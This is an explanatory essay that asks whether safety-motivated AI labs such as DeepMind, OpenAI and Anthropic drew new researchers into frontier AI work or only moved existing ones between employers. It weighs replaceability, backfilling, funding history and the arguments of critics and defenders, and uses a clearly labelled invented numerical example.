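# Did safety-motivated AI labs draw new researchers into frontier work, or move existing ones between employers?

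## What the question is and how to count an answer

Frontier research is work on the most capable general AI systems of the time and the methods that make them possible. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the organisations that do much of it, and each had founders who gave the safe development of advanced AI as a reason for starting the lab. They count as safety-motivated labs for that reason, regardless of what they did afterwards.

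People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether safety-motivated labs made things better or worse. Part of the argument is whether the labs brought people into frontier research who would otherwise have done something else, or hired people who would have done much the same work at Google or Facebook. If advanced AI is dangerous, a lab that enlarges the research effort also shortens the time left to make it safe. The careers charity 80,000 Hours judges in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the overwhelming majority of jobs at such companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful systems. That judgment is about one person joining an existing company. Whether the company's existence added anyone to the field is a separate question, and answering it requires some counting.

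### The employers

Nearly everyone in the field trained at a university, funded by some mixture of government grants, charitable money and fees. As late as 2012, that funding was enough to produce leading work. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming graphics cards at the University of Toronto to build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data).

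Companies were already entering the field. According to Google DeepMind, Google Brain started in 2011 at X, Google's workshop for speculative projects. Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google began it with Andrew Ng, a visiting professor from Stanford, and Google funded it. In 2013 Google acquired the AlexNet team by buying the small firm that Hinton had set up with his two students. Facebook, now Meta, followed in December 2013, when Yann LeCun joined as founding director of its research lab FAIR (Fortune, 2025); he kept his chair at New York University. Neither company gave the dangers of advanced AI as its reason for opening a lab. FAIR attracted researchers with open publication and good colleagues. In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), a member of the lab says the promise of working with the best researchers in the world was part of the draw.

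DeepMind is older than both. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 with money from private investors, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had become worried about AI. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI first among the century's risks to humanity. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged Brain into it in 2023.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges from backers including Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In the previous two years, both men had called advanced AI a threat to human survival. In its founding announcement, OpenAI put benefit to humanity ahead of financial return.

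Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to AI safety, with Tallinn leading the first large round of investment. By then the field was far bigger and richer than in 2010 or 2015, so an answer that holds for DeepMind may not hold for Anthropic.

### Where the recruit would have gone, and who took the empty chair

Suppose OpenAI hires someone from Google Brain. People often confuse the question of what that person would have been doing if OpenAI had not existed with the question of what happened to the job at Google.

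Whether a lab drew in a recruit or moved them between employers depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the lab not existed. The usual evidence is the recruit's outside option, the best alternative open to them when the lab hired them, such as a rival's offer or a university post. The lab has drawn someone in if they would otherwise not have done frontier research, and has reshuffled the field if they would have done similar research for another employer. Recruits come from universities and rival labs, but also from work outside AI research, such as physics, finance and ordinary software engineering. A physicist who would have stayed in physics is the clearest case of drawing in.

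A researcher's outside option, meaning what she would do if she turned the lab down, is close to the counterfactual but not identical, because the lab still exists and is bidding for her. Without the lab, a rival's offer might be different, since some offers are counter-offers. If Google doubles a researcher's pay to keep her, for example, her outside option is better partly because she might join the lab. Google might also have hired fewer people in the first place if there had been less competition for researchers. Documented offers are therefore good evidence of the kind of work someone would have done without the lab, but weaker evidence of how many such jobs would have existed.

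Backfilling happens when the old employer hires someone to replace a researcher who has left. How much it achieves depends on replaceability, meaning how closely the next available person's work would match that of the researcher who was hired away.

### The accounting rule

A hire's net contribution to frontier research is what the person does at the new lab (*a*), minus what they would have done elsewhere (*b*), plus what their replacement adds at the old employer (*c*). The lab's total effect is the sum of *a* − *b* + *c* over everyone it hires. All three terms count only frontier work, so they exclude a professor's other research, however good it is.

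To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a new lab hires 100 people: 20 from universities, 60 from rival labs and 20 from outside the field. Each produces 1 unit of frontier work there. Without the new lab, each university recruit would have produced 0.3 units, each recruit from a rival lab 0.9, and each outsider none.

| Origin (invented figures) | Hires | Work at the new lab | Work they would have done otherwise | Gain with no backfilling | Gain if rivals refill their seats |
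|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 20 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Rival labs | 60 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 36 |
| Outside the field | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 70 |

The lab appears to have added 100 units, but without backfilling it has added 40. The 20 outsiders account for 20 of those units, while the 60 people from rivals, who make up most of the staff, account for only 6.

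In the last column, the rivals fill their 60 vacant seats with newcomers to frontier work, who produce 0.5 units each. That adds 30 units, all from people the new lab doesn't employ, and brings the total to 70. A lab can enlarge the field this way even if it hires no newcomers itself. If it took all 100 of its people from rivals, the direct gain would be only 10 units, but the same backfilling would bring the total to 60, compared with 70 for a lab that hired entirely from universities.

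This depends on who the replacements are. If the 60 replacements were already producing 0.5 units each in other frontier jobs, hiring them adds nothing and the total falls back to 40, unless their old employers hire newcomers in turn. If they came from universities, where they were producing 0.3 units each, hiring them adds 12 units and the total is 52. Each vacancy can set off a chain of hires, which ends when an employer hires someone new to frontier work or leaves the job unfilled.

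The first term can also change. Talent concentration, the gathering of a large share of the leading researchers in a few organisations, may change what those researchers get done. If the 60 recruits from rivals each produced 1.5 units at the new lab, because they had better colleagues or were allowed to try something their old managers would not permit, the gain would rise by 30 units, as much as from backfilling. Moving researchers between employers can therefore still have an effect. The example assumes only a small improvement, from 0.9 to 1, and a reader who thinks the main benefit came from bringing these particular people together would assume a larger one.

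### How replaceable is a researcher?

Career advisers worked on the third term, replaceability, before anyone applied it to AI labs. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, took it up early as an argument about jobs. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have treated most of those patients. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, defines replaceability as a worker's actual impact divided by their apparent impact. If the surgeon's true contribution is 10 lives, the factor is 10 percent. Todd's interviewer notices that this scale runs backwards, because a perfectly replaceable worker scores zero. The definition on the EA Forum, the movement's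 discussion site, also runs backwards: the degree to which a role's impact would vary if the next most likely candidate held it.

Taken strictly, the argument implies that someone else would do the work anyway, a claim often made in defence of working at AI companies. 80,000 Hours backed away from that reading in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where it apologised for having sometimes presented too simple a view and gave several reasons why the discount is hard to estimate. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the person it chose is probably better than the runner-up, and the runner-up does something else instead, which has its own effects. The same reasons apply to a Google team that has just lost a researcher to OpenAI.

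One question is how much better the person who left is than the next one available. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) models this in a spreadsheet by drawing applicants at random and comparing the best with the second best. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. In a log-normal distribution, a few people are many times better than the rest. The gap then grows with the number of applicants, at least when the spread is wide enough, so a larger applicant pool can make the best person harder to replace.

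The gaps between applicants are much smaller further down the ranking. Under the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. A rival may be unable to replace its most gifted researcher at any price, but it may lose little when a good but ordinary member of a large team leaves. The 0.5 in the invented example is an average over both cases. The model's author was unsure which distribution fits real jobs, and found that errors in judging applicants shrink the gaps. Still, the difference between the two cases is a reason not to answer the question about the labs by looking only at their most famous recruits.

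There also have to be enough replacements. In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked how many extra jobs are created when one more person offers to work in a field. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the answer lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 when workers and employers respond equally strongly to a change in pay. Kuhn uses the same model in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* to argue that nobody is fully replaceable, even at an ordinary firm.

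A new lab adds an employer, whereas the charity added a worker. Its effect depends on *s*, how strongly the number of willing and able researchers responds to pay, and *d*, how strongly employers cut back when pay rises. When the lab creates one new job, it pushes pay up slightly. Total employment in the field then rises by *s*/(*s* + *d*) of a job, and other employers give up the remaining *d*/(*s* + *d*). If no amount of money can produce another capable researcher, *s* is zero and the lab only moves existing researchers between employers. If many able people would join the field for better pay, *s* is large and nearly every job the lab creates adds a person to the field, even when the lab itself hired from Google.

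The model treats researchers as interchangeable, but top researchers are not. 80,000 Hours advises dropping the model for very specialised work, where employers practise threshold hiring, meaning they take everyone who clears a certain bar and would take more if they could find them. Todd described AI safety research this way in 2020, with DeepMind and OpenAI among the groups that had money to spare. 80,000 Hours later took the high pay and fast hiring at frontier companies as signs of the same shortage. Under threshold hiring, someone new who clears the bar adds almost one full researcher to the field. But a rival that loses someone has no qualified replacements waiting, so the position stays empty or goes to someone weaker.

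The answer can change over time because training a researcher takes years. A shortage that makes *s* close to zero in a new lab's first year can ease over the following ten years as salaries attract students to the field. In the invented example, the same lab might be worth about 40 units at first and closer to 70 later, so estimates made in different years could differ and both be right.

### What records of moves can show

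Much of the evidence on the labs consists of records of moves in CVs, professional profiles and the affiliations that researchers print on their papers. These records are good for finding out where people came from, and with enough of them one can also calculate an arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people an employer hires into research and engineering roles for each person who leaves them. A high ratio suggests that the employer is competing successfully for staff. It does not show whether the field as a whole has grown, since a lab could hire eight people for each one it lost and take all eight from other labs in the field.

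Where someone came from is also a poor guide to where they would otherwise have gone. A new PhD who joins OpenAI from Berkeley is counted as a university recruit, but if she had an offer from Google Brain, OpenAI has only changed which lab employs her. Conversely, an engineer who moves from Google's advertising business to Anthropic looks like a hire from a rival, though he may never have done AI research and might not otherwise have started. A dataset must also classify people like LeCun, who have held company and university posts at the same time.

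Records of moves are even less useful for studying backfilling, the hiring of replacements for people who left. One can check whether Google Brain kept growing after some of its people left for OpenAI, and growth would at least rule out that all their positions stayed empty. But it wouldn't show how fast Brain would have grown without the departures, or whether the new hires were new to frontier work.

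Suppose the invented lab makes the same hires, 20 from universities, 60 from rivals and 20 from outside, but all 20 university recruits had offers from rival labs, where each would have produced 0.9 units. If the rivals fill none of the empty seats, the gain is 28 units, compared with 70 under the earlier assumptions, which included backfilling. The list of moves is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

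## The view that the labs drew new people into frontier research

Most of the people who say that the labs enlarged the field come from the communities that first worried about AI, and they partly blame themselves. They say that their own ideas, money and recruits helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which then drew in people who would otherwise have done something else. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science, has suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruism's concern about AI was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, repeated the suggestion in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. He didn't endorse it, but said he hadn't seen the movement give it much attention.

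Put together from what its holders have written, the argument goes like this:

1. Between 2010 and 2015, hardly any respectable employer would pay people to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human beings across the whole range of mental work.
2. The new labs offered that work along with a mission to do it safely, which gave able people a reason to join.
3. Many of those people had good careers open to them elsewhere.
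4. Once the labs existed, they raised the pay and prestige of frontier research, and this brought in still more people, some of whom went to work for rivals.

If the first three premises hold, the typical recruit would have done little frontier work without the labs, so the term *b* in the accounting rule is small. Pay and prestige, by contrast, increase the supply of researchers, so they could enlarge the field even if all of OpenAI's first employees had come from Google.

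### Who would pay for work on AGI

Altman is the best-known source for the claim that there was little room for AGI work, though he has an interest in the story. *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) reports that he told Bloomberg it was impossible to overstate how far AGI was from the mainstream in 2014. "People were afraid to talk to me," he said, because he was telling them he wanted to start an AGI effort.

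But by 2014, DeepMind had been pursuing AGI for four years, and Google bought it that year. So the premise is strongest for DeepMind in 2010 and weaker for OpenAI in 2015. It hardly applies to Anthropic, which started in 2021, when several companies were already paying for this work.

People could also do frontier research without calling it AGI research. A researcher at Google Brain in 2014 could spend her days training larger neural networks without anyone mentioning AGI, and those methods are part of frontier research as defined here. If someone who joined OpenAI would otherwise have worked at Brain, OpenAI only changed her employer, even if managers at Brain would have dismissed its mission.

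In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*, Altman says he recruited people by asking them to come and build AGI. He says the idea was so heretical that it put off 99 percent of people, and that those who remained were talented, original people he could never have hired to build another photo-sharing app.

He names AGI as the attraction and doesn't mention safety, which is a problem for the second premise as critics usually put it. Someone who joined because the goal was thrilling still counts as drawn in if she would otherwise have been doing something else, but the safety movement is then less to blame.

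The photo-sharing comparison supports the critics in one respect, since it suggests that OpenAI was competing with ordinary start-ups for some of its people, who would have done no frontier research at a start-up. But a pitch that puts off 99 people in 100 leaves mostly those who already believed in AGI, and many of them were presumably working on AI already. Ilya Sutskever, Altman's most prized recruit, certainly was. According to Dyos, Altman "stalked" him at a conference until he caught him in a hallway, and by then Sutskever had been part of the AlexNet team that Google bought.

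### Ideas, money and recruits

Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, traced the labs' funding on the EA Forum. Tallinn and Musk invested early in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was an effective altruist. Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt also invested in Anthropic. Remmelt asked what would have happened if nobody had offered this money when the labs were starting up.

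Remmelt also listed indirect help. 80,000 Hours recommended jobs at the labs, and AI Safety Camp trained researchers. Musk attended a 2015 conference on AI safety and later co-founded OpenAI. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, an event run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of AI. Thinkers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took jobs at DeepMind. Remmelt preferred to start with the grants because he thought discussion of the indirect help would easily become speculative.

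Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was about 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, though not necessarily paid. Its main purpose was to get Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. One defender of the grant, who thought it was possibly the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, still considered the money trivial compared with the work of the effective altruists who joined OpenAI. He estimated that they had brought advanced AI six months to three years closer, a larger effect than most people he talked to would estimate. He said most of them would have joined without the grant.

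Altman has supported the critics' argument about ideas. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that he said Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded MIRI and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. It also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) dates Altman's remark to 3 February 2023. In the same message, Altman claimed that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI and had got many of the people now building it interested in the first place.

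Altman's remark was partly a jibe, because it held Yudkowsky responsible for a company he had attacked for years and whose launch he had called a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. The claim about DeepMind doesn't depend on Altman's word, since Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founders at its event. The claim about OpenAI depends on Altman's own account of what influenced him eight years earlier, which is weak evidence of what would have happened without that influence.

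Even if all of it is true, this evidence concerns why the labs exist. A lab could exist entirely because of the safety movement and still hire all its staff from Google. To know whether the labs enlarged the field, one also needs to know what their staff would otherwise have done, and the critics offer much less evidence about that. One sceptic answered them with a list of people who would have worked on AI without Yudkowsky's circle: Hassabis, Sutskever, Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Alex Graves. This is a fair reply about the field's leaders, but we can infer little from it about the hundreds of less famous people the labs hired.

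The Oxford thinkers who went to DeepMind support the third premise better, because they could have stayed in academic work on the long-term future. But if they wrote about ethics and policy at DeepMind, the lab hired them from outside the field without adding to frontier research.

### "Others would have done it anyway"

The usual defence of the labs is that someone else would have built the same things. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, defended a version of this in a 2023 exchange about whether a careful AI lab could do good by staying at the frontier. He granted that another strong competitor pushes the others to go faster, but he thought the effect was small because, with many players, each faces plenty of competition whatever any one of them does.

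A critic replied that he generally distrusted arguments that others would have done it anyway, because they require confidence about a world nobody has seen and tend to leave out second-order effects. One more serious lab makes other companies more likely to invest, because it shows that competing is possible. Such effects are hard to calculate in advance, though people can sometimes observe them later. He also disputed the premise that there were many players. He said that almost nobody at the time was near OpenAI and Anthropic in the systems they had released, and he guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer.

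Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to conclude that releasing a product a few months early would make advanced AI arrive a few months early. The effect depends on what investors and new recruits respond to. If they respond to excitement, releasing ChatGPT earlier starts the rush of money and people earlier. If they respond to what the systems can do, the release date matters little, because GPT-4 would have been just as impressive either way. He guessed that the actual effect was somewhere between these two cases. He also expected the companies already at work before ChatGPT to do most of the research in the months that followed, however many newcomers arrived.

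The second-order effect is another form of the fourth premise. If Google's managers approved a larger research team because OpenAI had frightened them, and filled it with physicists and software engineers, OpenAI would have enlarged the field through people it never employed. A study of OpenAI's own staff could not detect this. The effect is also hard for critics to establish, because the same growth might have come from Google noticing for itself that large models worked.

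Karnofsky also thought the danger of speeding up AI development had shrunk. He said he was considerably more worried about it in mid-2022 than a year later, after ChatGPT had drawn the world's attention. People who think the safety movement did a lot of harm early on sometimes make a similar concession. They say that most AI researchers didn't take AGI seriously before about 2020, so the safety movement supplied a small share of all the work on making AI more powerful, but a much larger share of the work by people aiming at AGI. Now that the goal is common, they argue, persuading one more person to care about it makes less difference.

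Others in the same debate don't accept that concession. They argue that many researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, whereas people who worked out the idea for themselves tend to draw up the plans that everyone else follows. On this view, the movement's recruits remain unusually hard to replace. This claim is about their quality, so it could be true even if the number of new entrants were modest. It needs better support, since early believers in any successful idea look far-sighted afterwards.

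### A history without the labs

One defender of the labs imagined a world without them in a short piece of fiction, which he admitted was not evidence. In his story, nobody warns about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never open, but AlexNet still happens. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research, and engineers working on machine translation still invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Without DeepMind to make it glamorous, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is used for traffic routing and advertising auctions. Language models arrive in 2021 as a dull feature of cloud computing. Nobody tries to make them much bigger until the middle of the decade, when the companies discover that larger models are worth building and can suddenly afford to make them much larger.

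The author thinks this ending is worse than our own situation, because nobody uses the slow start to work on safety and progress is faster once it begins. Other defenders also expect faster progress after a delay, because video game sales would have kept funding better graphics processors and anyone who tried large models later would have had stronger hardware. One of them said he had been tinkering with odd AI projects for fun before he turned to safety, and would almost certainly have noticed the opportunity himself.

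The story has some force as a reply to the charge that the labs did harm, but it mostly supports the critics' view of whom the labs drew in. In it, DeepMind attracts talent, and without the labs the field is smaller and duller for a decade. One reader objected that the world would have looked much the same by 2025, perhaps six months to a year behind, because thinking machines had been a staple of science fiction and philosophy classes for years and ambitious programmers would have pursued the idea anyway. The author replied that this reasoning treats technology as predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft or Facebook would have chosen to focus on language models, and pointed out that solar power had languished for a couple of decades when investors lost interest.

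If the defenders are right about the chips, some of the people the labs drew in would have entered frontier research later anyway. A physicist who joined OpenAI in 2016 might have joined a Google team in 2021. The lab then gets credit or blame for only five years of her work. Letting *b* vary from year to year in the accounting rule captures this, and makes the labs' contribution largest in their early years.

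### Job boards and training programmes

The movement is still sending people to the labs. It runs programmes that train researchers in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at frontier companies alongside jobs elsewhere. Critics were objecting by 2021, when several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, including Dario Amodei, had just left and the 80,000 Hours job board still listed OpenAI vacancies unrelated to safety. One critic asked why people who were really alarmed weren't calling for measures such as getting other AI organisations to refuse to hire anyone who stayed at OpenAI in a non-safety job, though the critic was not advocating this.

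In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt describes trying to get such listings taken down. He wrote privately to 80,000 Hours and said he would go public if it did not respond within two weeks. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged, a software engineering post on a team handling human data, because the advertisement now looked more focused on making AI powerful than it had when first listed. He complains that little else changed, and that the board kept listing jobs that help the labs grow commercially, such as prompt engineer, IT support and senior software engineer.

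Whether these listings draw people into frontier research depends on the job. A senior software engineer might well come from a bank or an online shop, and so be new to the field. Someone in IT support would also be new, but would add to frontier research only by freeing others to do more of it. A safety researcher who has just finished a doctorate in machine learning could probably have found a similar post at a rival lab.

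Placement figures from training programmes have the same weakness as other records of moves, since they don't show which graduates would have applied to frontier companies without the programme. A programme that picks people with strong records in machine learning may place many of them at labs while changing few careers, whereas one that takes philosophers and physicists could place fewer people but bring more new ones into frontier research.

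### What the recruits changed

Many defenders accept that safety-minded people went to the labs in large numbers, but argue that this was good because they changed what the labs did. Karnofsky has said that OpenAI is probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company he would expect to exist in its place. He assumes that there would have been such a company, in which case OpenAI's ordinary researchers would have had somewhere similar to work, and OpenAI mainly changed the character of the leading lab.

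The evidence for this is mixed. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Some supporters of Open Philanthropy's grant took this as proof that the grant had succeeded. Doubters noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate for four years, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the total. OpenAI dissolved the team doing this research in May 2024, the month Sutskever left the company.

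Insider testimony is also hard to get. A researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote that former staff with a poor opinion of OpenAI felt constrained about saying so publicly, and that he had a conflict of interest because he now worked for a competitor. His own move was clearly a case of an existing researcher changing employers.

Critics and defenders of the safety recruits disagree about how much extra speed to accept in exchange for more caution. One defender of the grant said he would happily make the race 0.001 percent faster if OpenAI became 5 percent more focused on safety. His opponent leaned towards thinking that even a 0.1 percent speed-up would outweigh that gain, but said a decent counterargument could change his mind. Neither had measured the speed or the focus. Both also assumed that the recruits differed from the people who would otherwise have had their jobs. If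 the next candidate would have done the same research with the same attitude, the recruits neither sped up the labs nor made them more careful.

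## The view that the labs only moved researchers between employers

Many people who know the field think the labs mostly hired researchers who would have done frontier work anyway. Some conclude that the labs changed little. Others think the labs changed a great deal, because researchers from several employers did different work once they shared an employer. The two groups disagree about the term *a* in the accounting rule, which is what a recruit accomplishes at the new lab.

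### The case that little changed

The labs had very few people to hire. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that in 2010 everyone who truly believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and that three of them were founding DeepMind. A new lab can't produce more of them in a year or two, so it has to compete for them. By the time OpenAI opened, Google had bought the AlexNet team and Facebook had hired LeCun. In the supply-and-demand model, *s* was close to zero, so any researcher OpenAI gained was one that somebody else lost.

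Universities wanted the same people but couldn't offer them the same work. Gwern puts the cost of the computer that trained AlexNet in 2012 at perhaps $1,500, and the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 at about $5 million, more than 3,000 times as much. Anyone who wanted to stay at the frontier therefore had to join a company sooner or later, and OpenAI was one of several they could join. This argument only applies to people who wanted to stay at the frontier. If a professor would otherwise have kept her post and worked on cheaper problems, the lab that hired her did draw her into frontier work.

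OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman reasoned in a similar way in a 2015 email to Musk, saying that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. If he was right, the work would have gone ahead without OpenAI, but many of its early staff might have spent 2016 working on something else.

A sceptic who argued with Gwern online in 2020 claimed that language models were already growing without OpenAI. Nvidia, the chipmaker, had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), almost as an afterthought. Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion, apparently to test its own software. Neither company was trying to build AGI. They built bigger models because bigger models worked better, and the sceptic expected them to continue in modest steps and reach the same point as OpenAI at most a few years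 later. Gwern replied that a few years is enough to decide who gets there first. If the sceptic was right about the delay, OpenAI brought the work forward by a few years at most, rather than creating it.

### "Someone else would take the job"

People deciding whether to join a lab today often make an argument that sounds similar. They reason that if they turn the job down, somebody else will take it, so their choice won't affect how fast AI advances. They add that they probably care more about safety than the next applicant, so they may as well take it.

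In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, a critic of the labs wrote that this argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that an engineer who joins a lab is no better at the job than the next engineer, and so doesn't speed up AI development. The critic thought this might well be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on it. The second is that the engineer's work nevertheless makes AI noticeably safer, which he doubted because labs put safety researchers under heavy pressure to serve the next product. The third, which he rejected outright, is that the engineer could do nothing more useful elsewhere, for example in policy.

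He always advises engineers to say no, but one of his arguments gives the reshuffling view some support. He told people who join a lab to learn that anyone a frontier lab now hires for machine-learning research is probably already good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. Such a recruit has good alternatives to the lab, although "elsewhere" might mean a safety charity, where she would do no frontier research.

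80,000 Hours is also skeptical of the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. The person a lab hires is probably better than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. It adds that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done without you. That may be good moral advice, but it has no bearing on how many researchers the labs added.

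The claim that the labs only moved researchers between employers fits badly with the someone-else argument, which holds that if a worried applicant refuses a lab job, someone else will take it. If capable people outside the labs are ready to take any refused job, Google could have hired from the same group to replace the researchers it lost to OpenAI, and the field would have grown by roughly the number of jobs OpenAI created. If there are no such people, the labs did only move researchers around, but then anyone who refuses a job leaves a gap.

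The claims that the labs only moved researchers between employers and that "someone else would do it" can both be true if the people queuing for the labs' jobs already do frontier research for less attractive employers that can't replace them. People who say "someone else would do it" rarely offer evidence that the queue is made up of such people.

### Eleven anonymous answers

For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should take a job that makes AI systems more capable. It published the 11 answers it received. Three mainly advise against such jobs, a fourth is sceptical by default, and the other seven accept them in some circumstances. 80,000 Hours chose the people partly because they held a range of views, so these numbers can't show what most experts think, but the respondents' reasons are informative.

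The most favourable answers treat the effect of one more person as very small. Expert 10 says that an engineer or researcher usually has a small marginal impact, which isn't hard to outweigh by helping the organisation do better safety research. Expert 8 estimates that one more researcher is an increase of 1/6,000, based on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field. Expert 8 adds that companies are already spending billions on the same work.

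Expert 8 then says this doesn't apply to big actors such as significant labs or funders. That exception matters a lot here because a lab hires dozens of people, and sixty recruits would be 1 percent of the 6,000.

The recruits would also be a much larger share of the researchers who matter most. Expert 6 separates work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as training large models more efficiently, from the rest of machine learning, and puts most academic research in the second group. If, for illustration, one NeurIPS author in 20 works on the bottlenecks, that is 300 people, and 60 recruits are a fifth of them. The reshuffling argument also applies to projects, since Expert 6 notes that some work on bottlenecks has less effect than it seems to because other people are doing something very similar anyway.

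Expert 9, who advises against capabilities work, thinks the field has an "extreme concentration of talent", in which the top researchers and engineers each account for a large share of total progress. On that view, 1/6,000 is far too low for some people and too high for most. Expert 11 also makes an exception for unusually large contributions, saying that a capabilities job at a large lab can do good if it builds trust between the labs and with the public, but that an employee should not reveal a stroke of genius that would bring AGI six months closer.

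Expert 5 shares the critics' worry about newcomers the labs attract but never employ, and objects to showing off exciting results or making AI companies look very profitable.

80,000 Hours used these answers in its review of work at leading labs, and it has grown more cautious since. In 2023, it thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good, although it guessed that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall. In its August 2024 revision, it said a pretty reasonable rule, with exceptions, was "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" towards transformative AI. 80,000 Hours didn't recommend for or against the labs as a whole in either version.

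According to the 2024 review, government institutes, non-profit organisations and academic groups also offer many more good jobs in AI safety than they used to. A safety researcher who joins Anthropic today may therefore be giving up a job that involves no frontier research. Fewer such jobs existed in 2015, which is a reason to doubt that reshuffling is equally common in every period.

### The case that gathering them mattered

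According to the other reshuffling argument, OpenAI's researchers would have had good jobs at Google or Facebook, but would not have built the same things there. Gwern's account of OpenAI around 2020 is the best-known example.

This view starts with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from the internet. Most people, including Gwern, expected such a large increase to bring diminishing returns. Instead, GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.

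Gwern took this as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become steadily more capable, and eventually intelligent, as people make them bigger and train them on more data with more computing power.

He then asked why OpenAI had got there first. Computing power doesn't explain it. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train (one petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second gets through in a day). That was only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind had trained to play the board game Go. Of DeepMind and Google Brain, Gwern wrote that "they have the hardware, they have the budgets, they have the people." He thought they lacked a vision:

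- Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and built large models mainly when it expected to use them in a product such as Google Translate.
- DeepMind thought AGI would need the right algorithms, which it would have to find one at a time, rather like rebuilding a brain module by module. It scaled up a method generously once the method had worked on a hard problem. With Google paying the bills, it had no need to stake everything on one idea.
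- FAIR, in Gwern's view, wasn't interested.

OpenAI had less money and far fewer people than DeepMind, so it could never have won by copying DeepMind's approach. It had little to lose by betting on scale. It added a for-profit arm that could take investment to pay for the bet.

Four years later, in *Is OpenAI OK?* (2024), Gwern put more weight on the people. He credited OpenAI's early success to the "taste" of Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Jared Kaplan, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, with Andrej Karpathy as a fellow traveller. They bet on large models trained on raw text just when those began to work. He lists Christiano and Amodei as members of the safety team, whose work included training models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique he notes later helped make chatbots useful. So if gathering these people mattered, some of the effect came from having people who worried about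 AI work alongside people who wanted to make it bigger.

In another online debate in 2020, a former MIRI employee suggested that some researchers with a good idea don't much care which problem they apply it to. If so, an employer can greatly change their impact by giving them a different problem, such as detecting cancer instead of guiding missiles.

### What it would have taken at Google

Gwern's account holds only if a large employer was unwilling to back the same people in the same project. The evidence for this is suggestive, but much of it comes from observing companies from outside. Gwern inferred what Google Brain and DeepMind believed partly from the scorn that machine-learning researchers expressed on Twitter, and from what the two labs had not built. He noted that 152 days after GPT-3, no rival had released a comparable model or even passed Microsoft's 17 billion parameters, leaving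 aside "sparse" models, which use only part of the network at a time and so look bigger than they are.

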